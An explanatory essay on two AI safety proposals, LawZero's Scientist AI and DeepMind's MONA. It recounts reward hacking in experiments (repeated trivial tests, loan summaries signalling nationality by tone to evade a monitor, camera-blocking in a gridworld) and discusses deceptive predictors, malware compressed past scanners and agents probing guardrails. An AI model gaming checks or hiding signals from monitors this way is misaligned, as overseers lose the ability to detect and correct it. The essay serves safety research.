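The bank example suggests a more direct test than rhymes. Researchers could tell a model how strongly readers will respond to its forecast, then vary that strength. A forecaster that ignores its effects should not move towards 0 or 1 merely because its influence has grown. One that seeks the best score should exaggerate slightly when its influence is weak and report an extreme when its influence is strong. Passing would be reassuring about ordinary models, but less so about a deceptive one, which could recognise the test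 and report what its developers hoped to see.

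## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

A counterfactual oracle learns from real events, but only from those its answers could not have influenced. Scientist AI's developers would instead train it on a fixed set of past data and never score it on what happens after people read its answers.

The design comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, a few months after he and others first proposed the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in more detail and adds a mathematical argument for its safety.

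The training goal for Scientist AI is a truthful question-answerer, one of the types in Hubinger's list. A user enters a statement, and the system returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but only of which words come next.

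In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They think removing any one of these makes a system much less dangerous. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, allow few affordances and remove nearly all goal-directedness.

### Separating facts from claims

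If the web filled with flat-Earth pages, a language model trained on them would become more likely to generate text claiming that the Earth is flat. LawZero's remedy is to relabel the data before training, a step it calls contextualization.

Each record becomes either a factual statement or a communication act. Factual statements are direct measurements, the outputs of code that somebody has run, and proven results. Everything else, even a claim in a scientific paper, becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false. A remark that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!", becomes a record that somebody said it.

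The relabelling removes the incentive to imitate human characters, because training rewards the model for explaining why people wrote what they did, not for writing as they would. It also lets users ask whether a claim is true without asking what a person would say about it.

However, outside mathematics and scientific measurement, nearly all the data would be communication acts, so the model would rarely see a factual statement about history or politics. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to include "X is true" as one possible explanation whenever the data contains "A wrote X". Nobody directly observes whether X is true, so the model must treat it as a latent variable and assign it a probability. A second component, the Explainer, suggests other explanations, such as the author's motives.

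### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

On this approach, the correct probability is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one starts with the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 20 per cent. If the drug works, there is a 95 per cent chance that its manufacturer will say it does. If it doesn't work, there is still an 80 per cent chance that the manufacturer will say it does, so the manufacturer's claim raises the probability only to 23 per cent. An independent trial would report success 90 per cent of the time if the drug works and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so a successful trial then raises the probability from 23 to 84 per cent. A text predictor continuing the manufacturer's brochure would write that the drug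 works whether or not it does, because the brochure would contain that claim either way.

Scientist AI's hypotheses are causal models, programs that describe how some features of the world determine others. Shorter programs can start with higher probabilities. No computer could calculate the exact posterior, so LawZero would train a neural network, starting from random parameters, to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call this network the Predictor. They list requirements for its training objective, chiefly that only the exact posterior gets a perfect score, but they do not provide a finished objective.

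The Predictor can answer directly or average its answers over several sets of explanations from the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest a proof sketch, and the Predictor would estimate whether the steps hold. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer need not be neutral as long as the Predictor is.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports its estimate without regard to the effects of reporting it. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the evidence is poor or the network approximates the posterior badly.

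### Releasing or withholding an answer

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls what users see. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event H, chosen by the designers, both if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. A Predictor used this way is called a guardrail.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

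The guardrail measures the added risk as

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold),

where Q is the Predictor's probability and logit p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), also called the log-odds. It counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. An answer that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would have a Δ of about 2.3.

Small risks can accumulate, though. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold, although no single answer looked dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers must check or assume that the total stays within a limit for each deployment.

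The scaffold also deals with performative prediction. It queries the Predictor about what would happen if a given forecast became public, and searches for one that would still be accurate. In the earlier bank example with three honest reports, it could choose the 10 per cent report because publishing it makes a bank failure less likely. This is a preference between outcomes, but the preference would be written in code that people can read and audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions remains an open problem.

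### What consequence-invariance forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if it never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of its answers. Developers also can't release several versions and keep the one with the best record, because that would resemble the selection that led Krueger and colleagues' forecasters to make their own future predictions easier. They can't even reward the Predictor for preventing harm, since it might then distort its answers to do so.

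The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers. Training penalises it when those forecasts differ from the posterior, but not for causing the consequences.

Developers may keep the system's knowledge up to date by adding later observations to the data for a new training run. But the new Predictor would then learn from observations of a world that its predecessor had influenced. If developers also kept designs that had done well in use and dropped those that had done badly, they would be selecting for consequences between runs, even if every run followed the rule.

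Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every statement y, every context x and every such σ. In other words, if two futures differ only in ways that the prior treats alike, the predictor must treat them alike too.

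Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Publishing any forecast in that range makes it correct, so all of them are equally accurate. A predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast a 75 per cent chance of a step right whenever the marker was left of +5, and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was right of +5.

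Swapping left and right shows that this predictor isn't consequence-invariant. To be invariant, a predictor that gives 75 per cent to a step right at +3 must give 75 per cent to a step left at −3, but this one gives a step right the higher probability in both places. A predictor biased towards keeping the marker at 0 would pass this test, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also require the mathematical property only of the training process, since an untrained network makes random errors and would almost certainly fail it. They acknowledge that even this requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

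### The safety bound

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior, and the system would be safe as long as a guardrail using the exact posterior was adequate. Real training is imperfect, so the main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors it might produce.

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would increase the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss, or total error. It then uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. At every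 step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within any band, the dangerous fraction starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most R_shell × C_bad.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, with the same R_shell, the bound would be 1, which would not restrict the probability. Nobody knows the real values. Bengio and colleagues don't measure either quantity, and say that neither is "directly computable in practice".

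The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach a predictor that was impossible at the start. The case for safety therefore depends on whether the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is small because dangerous predictors are rare and consequence-invariant training does not directly favour them. They also assume that neither the prior nor the data was built to steer the posterior towards harm.

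### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses the game of Go to explain the argument for rarity. If about 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, the chance of winning by random play is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor that makes random errors is very unlikely to make exactly the errors needed to carry out a long, harmful plan.

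The July 2026 paper applies this to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 dangerous replies to each, so the guardrail would have to mistakenly approve all 10,000. If 1 in 100 predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and their theorem does not assume independence.

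Independence is doubtful because a neural network uses the same internal machinery to answer many questions. One misconception, such as that gradual influence never harms anyone, could produce all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1 in 1,000 predictors in a band had that misconception, at least 1 in 1,000 could be dangerous, however many separate mistakes the harm required. Such a predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem even if it had no goal.

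Rarity before training also proves little by itself. Random networks that can translate French are extraordinarily rare too, yet training routinely produces networks that can. Training rewards good translation and doesn't reward danger, which is a reason to expect a smaller C_bad but doesn't establish how small. If R_shell were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and training still produced a dangerous predictor once in 1,000 runs, the theorem would remain true, with a C_bad of at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁷.

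An appendix supports the rarity claim with a geometric argument. It treats the pattern of a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, roughly one for each question. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and all directions are equally likely. Then, on average, 1 per cent of a predictor's squared error falls in the harmful dimensions. If a predictor becomes dangerous when this share reaches 2 per cent, the chance of getting a dangerous one is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ by the appendix's formula.

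But the directions may not be equally likely. If the training objective hardly penalises errors on questions about harm, predictors with the same total loss can make much larger errors on those questions. If the average share rose to 2 per cent, roughly half of the predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail for this reason, and require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. This should help, though they don't show how much weight would be enough.

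They also suggest testing whether dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not establish that the fraction is tiny. Even if researchers examined a million randomly chosen predictors and could recognise every dangerous one, finding none would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in a million were dangerous. Random networks also almost never have a low loss, so researchers could not sample the most relevant bands directly.

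### Inner optimisers and hidden knowledge

The Predictor might contain an inner optimiser with goals of its own, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the theorem applies whatever causes the Predictor's errors. They say an inner optimiser could do harm only by producing a coordinated pattern of false reassurance, and that such patterns are rare and earn no reward. They add that it would have to keep its influence out of the explanations the system gives for its answers.

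This reply doesn't settle the case of deceptive alignment. Training can test a model on only a sample of all possible questions, so a model that lied only when it had a real opportunity might receive almost no penalty. As in the discussion of language models, we don't know whether training finds honest or deceptive predictors more easily. If it finds deceptive ones more easily, C_bad could be huge.

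The posterior might also give weight to the hypothesis that a malicious agent produced the data, which resembles the anthropic capture that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues reply that users could discover this hypothesis by asking the system to explain its data, and that if the posterior gave the hypothesis substantial weight, it would predict harm from the agent and the system would withhold more answers. This reply works if the suspected agent would cause harm in the world that the Predictor describes, but it works less well if the agent controls a simulation and makes a dangerous action look harmless there, because the posterior would then predict that the action was safe.

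In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answers. Developers might train the camera predictor from the earlier example to answer questions, using cases where they know the truth. In those cases, reporting what is true and reporting what a person watching the camera would believe could produce the same answers, so developers could not tell from the training results which one the model had learned.

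Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computing power, Scientist AI would not confidently assert a falsehood, though it might fail to mention something it knew. If it was unsure whether an action was harmful, its operators could refuse to take the action. Because future harms are uncertain, he suggests asking whether the posterior probability of harm falls in a range such as 0.90 to 0.95, which has a definite answer even though nobody knows whether the harm will occur.

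Bengio's argument requires "X is true" to mean the same thing inside the model as it does to people. He and his colleagues expect this because the model has to use the statement consistently with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. They think a hidden meaning should fit all of these less well. But when someone asked after his talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meaning would drift, and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

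Research on ordinary language models shows why a separate form for factual questions might be useful. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 78 per cent of a set of questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation. After a conversation about chakras, it answered none of them correctly, although it still got 95 per cent of general factual questions right. The paper also identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished true answers from false ones. After a conversation about consciousness, that direction reversed for questions on the subject, so a lie detector based on it would have labelled true answers false and false answers true. Scientist AI would treat such a conversation only as a record of what people had said, but experiments are needed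 to find out whether that would prevent the reversal.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. Even rare mistakes could matter a great deal. If 1 in a million of 10 billion records were wrongly labelled as fact, the Predictor would learn 10,000 claims as established truths. People could also try to plant false facts. The relabelling offers some protection, because it should turn a planted web page into a record that someone made a claim, but an attack on the relabelling program itself could bypass this protection.

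The argument doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes either. The theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger, so a hazard that the posterior misses would not count. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero will need to restrict access. For a public version, they suggest accepting only factual questions and banning questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug.

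Agents built on the Predictor are another omission, although LawZero wants to use it to supervise agents. The rarity argument concerns errors that arise by chance in training, whereas an agent can search for errors. If a guardrail wrongly approved 1 in 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that submitted 50,000 different ones would get about five approved. Bengio said in his talk that developers will have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail in this way. (A predictor that code calls repeatedly to choose actions can also become part of an agent itself.)

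*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that the proposal doesn't adequately address the consequences of success and would be subject to the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. It also argues that the method will probably fall short in theory and in practice. The agent-and-guardrail example partly supports the first concern, because a safe component doesn't make the whole system safe.

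*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines an earlier bound by Bengio and colleagues and focuses on realizability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses. The July 2026 paper still makes this assumption. If it is false, more evidence may only make the system more confident in the least wrong hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues defend it by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics or code. That makes the assumption more plausible for the ideal posterior, but a real network can represent only a tiny fraction of those hypotheses.

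*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also mentions others' objection that a system can't learn about causes without acting. Scientist AI could learn from records of experiments that people have run, so the objection seems too strong in general. But it would not run new experiments to decide between theories that fit the data equally well. It would average their predictions, and people would have to do the experiments.

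### What the Predictor could do and what it would cost

Used alone, the Predictor could forecast events, compare scientific hypotheses and estimate whether a piece of code was dangerous. It could not write the code or carry out a research project. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would lose none of a language model's knowledge, because users could in principle recover the same predictions of text by asking, for each possible next token, whether the passage continues with it. The paper does not test this claim. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, users asking one question at a time would need 100,000 questions per token, and the resulting text would again imitate human authors.

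Separate code could search databases, run simulations and give the results to the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow this if the code does so only to make the current answer more accurate. Such a system could be a useful research assistant, but it would compete poorly with an agent at work that mainly involves acting and adjusting to the results.

The Predictor could be useful as a guardrail even if it was less capable than agents at most tasks, because it would not have to replace them. But it would need to understand an agent's plans well enough to foresee their effects, and every check would add computation and delay. If the guardrail made two risk estimates per action and averaged over 20 sets of explanations for each, an agent that took 1,000 actions would require 40,000 evaluations. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that LawZero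 would also have to persuade AI companies to use the guardrail.

Relabelling each passage with only its website and date would take little computation, because developers often have that information already. Using a language model to pick out every claim and attribute it to a source would take much more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. If the relabelling model had a tenth as many parameters as the Predictor and wrote about as much text as it read, relabelling would add about 7 per cent to the computation for one pass of ordinary training. If it were as large as the Predictor, relabelling would add about two-thirds.

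These estimates suggest that relabelling need not be too expensive, but other costs may be larger. Training would have to generate and evaluate explanations as well as process the data. LawZero also doesn't plan to start from an existing language model, so it couldn't build on pre-training that other developers have paid for. However, its budget has grown. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, partly for computing infrastructure.

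The system was still under development at the time of that announcement. The July paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes experiments that the organisation proposes to run. Bengio and colleagues mention a relatively cheap one, in which researchers would fine-tune an existing language model on relabelled data with the new training objective and could then compare its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models. This could show whether the relabelling helps a model to separate what is true from what people say, but it would not show that a Predictor trained from scratch was safe.

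## MONA: an agent trained one step at a time

LawZero would never train Scientist AI on the results of its answers. That rule is hard to apply to agents, because they usually learn by trying things and finding out what works. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies a weaker rule. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each action, and an overseer's opinion of the action replaces all later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *MONA* in January 2025.

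MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in training through behaviour the designers did not want. In single-step reward hacking, one unwanted action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent follows an unwanted strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high total reward. For example, an agent might block a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught.

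Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect than single-step ones. There are more possible plans than single actions, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long plan can also lead to situations that people have never seen and can't judge well. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody notices. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks that the overseer can't recognise.

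### Crediting an action without its later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step t that gives the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T,

where rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns little now can still score well if it makes a large reward possible later. Agents learn to plan this way, but they can also learn to prepare a hack.

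MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action eventually leads to. In a blog post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing foresight that comes from optimisation with foresight that comes from the reward. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but each step has to make sense to the overseer in advance.

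Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.5, and a genuine attempt at the program then earns 0.6 because it fails some of them. Trivial tests earn 0.4, but a worthless program can pass them all and earn 1.0. The overseer gives the thorough tests an approval of 0.3 and the trivial ones 0. With γ at 1, the two methods score the first step as follows.

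| First step | Reward for tests | Later reward for program | Approval of tests | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests, while MONA favours the thorough ones. This doesn't require the overseer to realise that trivial tests are part of a hack, because the thorough tests would still score 0.1 higher if both kinds got the same approval. MONA would favour the trivial tests only if the overseer preferred them by more than 0.1.

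The change in optimisation is essential. Process supervision also rewards individual steps, but David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Filan that developers who use it to train reasoning models typically still optimise the sum of those rewards. An agent trained on the sum can accept a lower reward for one step to earn a higher one later.

### Which states the agent has an incentive to control

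Farquhar and colleagues state the difference formally in their Theorem 3.1. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's score.

Let sₜ be the state that the action at step t immediately produces. According to the theorem, a MONA agent choosing that action has an incentive to control sₜ, rₜ and Aₜ, but not the later states sₜ₊₁, …, s_T or the later rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from step t to the end. This follows because later rewards don't count towards the score for the current action under MONA, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

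The agent still has an incentive to influence Aₜ, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. The theorem also covers only what the objective rewards, and the forecasting experiments showed that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee myopic cognition.

### Trivial tests and biased loan summaries

The paper's two language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training credited the first step with the reward for the second. The judgement of the first step served as the approval.

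In the programming experiment, the agent read a problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. Another model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to consider how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. They told the agents to act as bad programmers, because the underlying model was already so good at these problems that it had little room to improve.

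After about 500 training steps, ordinary training had produced an obvious hack. Asked for a program to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary agents scored higher on the reward used in training, but MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests.

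A trivial test is still a correct test, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided the hack. Lindner told Filan that the rating model probably rated comprehensive tests somewhat higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't try a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected MONA to avoid the hack even then, because the model wouldn't start out writing trivial tests and nothing in training would push it towards them. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. MONA removes the reward for preparing a hack, but if the overseer rates trivial and comprehensive tests equally, the result depends on which kind the model already tends to write.

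MONA also didn't stop agents from cheating within the second step. Some wrote programs that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

In the loan experiment, the agent summarised an application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality, either Welsh or English, always predicted the correct decision. Checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision 70 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, so they used a monitor to penalise any summary that mentioned or hinted at it. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could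 average 1.

Ordinary training produced scores that were impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, the agent's score fell sharply. The agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant was a teacher whose income was only $355 more than her expenses. The agent presented her finances favourably when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was listed as English. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

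In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality in loan decisions, which made signalling it through tone easier to learn than stating it. So developers can't prevent hidden signals just by not penalising open ones.

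The short applications also made the loan task easier for MONA. Nothing in the first step rewarded the agent for including useful information, but it could repeat nearly everything relevant in its summary. Lindner expected worse results with long applications and a limit on summary length. Filan suggested that a summary might also reveal nationality by accident, and that the second step would then reward the agent for noticing. Lindner thought stronger training might have this effect, though it is less likely when the agent needs to pass on more than one fact.

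Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents compete in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids to signal how much they could pay, but they never settled on it. Ordinary and MONA agents ended up bidding similarly, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents this kind of cooperation.

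### Noisy approval in the camera gridworld

The third main experiment used a small grid, usually 4×4, because longer tasks were difficult to study with language models. The grid contains two boxes and a hole, and the designers want the agent to push only one box into the hole. The agent has up to 50 steps. It gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when a box goes in, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both and get almost twice the reward.

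To produce the approval, the researchers first trained an agent with a corrected reward, so that it pushed in only one box. They then estimated how much reward this agent could expect after each possible move. Blocking the camera gets little approval because the well-behaved agent would not then push in a second box.

The researchers also varied the horizon, which is how many steps of future reward the training took into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box. It learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough to include both the blocking and the extra reward.

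Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the hack still took the same number of steps to produce its reward. Some horizons were therefore still long enough for the task but too short for the hack, although this range shrank as the errors grew. Lindner gave about 5 to 15 steps as an example of such a range. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval did.

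Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but he also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A person who consistently misjudges the same kind of step could be more of a problem, because the agent could learn to rely on that mistake. Developers also won't know in advance which horizons are safe. Longer horizons were safe in a version of the grid where blocking the camera took more boxes, but developers who don't know what the hack is can't work out how many steps it takes.

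The researchers repeated the comparison with small neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data Google DeepMind released. Ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while MONA agents never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath confirmed what the released data show, but he did not retrain these agents, so his work is not an independent replication of the experiment.

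Heath also tested a more realistic source of approval. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results came from single runs. An agent that can hardly do the task may not be able to hack it either, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It suggests, though, that good approval may be hard to obtain even in a very simple world.

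### When approval depends on outcomes

Good approval is hard to provide, so developers might want to base it on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each of the agent's summaries to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, and the copy's decisions followed the signal. Although the agent was trained on one step at a time, the approval for that step now depended on the later reward.

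In the example with the tests, if the approval equals the reward that the program will later earn, it would be 0.6 for the thorough tests and 1.0 for the trivial ones. The MONA scores would then be 1.1 and 1.4, the same as under ordinary training. MONA therefore needs an overseer who is good at judging which steps are useful but doesn't reward a step just because it will lead to a high score.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

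| How the overseer judges a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | The agent can't learn steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn steps whose value the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting the hack behind it |
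| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and uses the final reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have made themselves.

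Even this method has a weakness, which Richard Ngo pointed out in a 2020 essay against myopic training. Filan describes Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book. If the overseer expects the book to sell well but doesn't notice that it is becoming propaganda for AI, the overseer will reward the first step towards propaganda. The agent can then learn a long-term hack without getting any credit for later rewards, because the overseer has already approved of the result it imagined.

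Filan's version of the problem is that an overseer with some foresight can be worse than one with none. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a step will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve it. One who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will disapprove. But one who foresees only the reward may approve the step. For example, if an agent proposes setting up a company, the overseer might correctly predict that it will make money without being able to tell how. Lindner thought this case was less likely than the other two, but he said the team had no general way to prevent it.

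Outcomes can also influence training without the overseer seeing them. If a developer trains several MONA agents and keeps the one with the best long-run results, this selection favours any agent that happened to find a multi-step hack. The same problem arises with Krueger and colleagues' forecasters.

### The cost of excluding plans that nobody understands

MONA agents can do better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. The agent can compare every possible action, including ones the expert would not have considered, and choose the one that would leave the expert in the best position. If the approval instead reflects what the best possible agent would earn, MONA produces an optimal agent, but anyone who could supply that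 approval would already know how to do the task perfectly.

The drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn.

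Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it seemed. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a top player's approval might have been enough. Other moves that programs discovered make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead, but a typical game lasts around 200, so an agent might learn even those with some help. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a model as strong as a good amateur, then measuring how much stronger than that model it became. This would be useful because how much MONA reduces performance is still mostly guesswork. In the paper's own experiments, MONA did worse only on the reward used for training, which was deliberately flawed.

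How much performance MONA gives up also depends on the length of a step, which the developer chooses. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. A research agent might work for an hour, instead of a day, before someone evaluates its approach. A more capable agent can do more damage in an hour, so its steps may have to be shorter, and the overseer then has to supply more of the planning. The method could therefore become least competitive for highly capable systems, which are the ones it is meant for.

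Longer horizons usually make agents more capable, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and loses 91. For similar reasons, the MONA paper could not prove that myopic training rules out hacks of a given length. The first step of a hack may look good for some other reason, and the agent can then find the rest one step at a time.

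MONA needs only a small change to the training algorithm. It may make training easier in one respect, because the agent learns early which first steps are promising and so explores more efficiently. Lindner expects that getting good approval will take the most resources. It might require a team of experts or a long investigation, and a long task has many steps to approve.

The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they did fairly low-stakes work and developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. It made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. In its example, an agent trained to make money starts sending out malicious software. If ordinary training penalises the agent whenever a scanner detects the software, the agent may learn to compress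 the files so that the scanner misses them. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the files would not look any more useful to the overseer.

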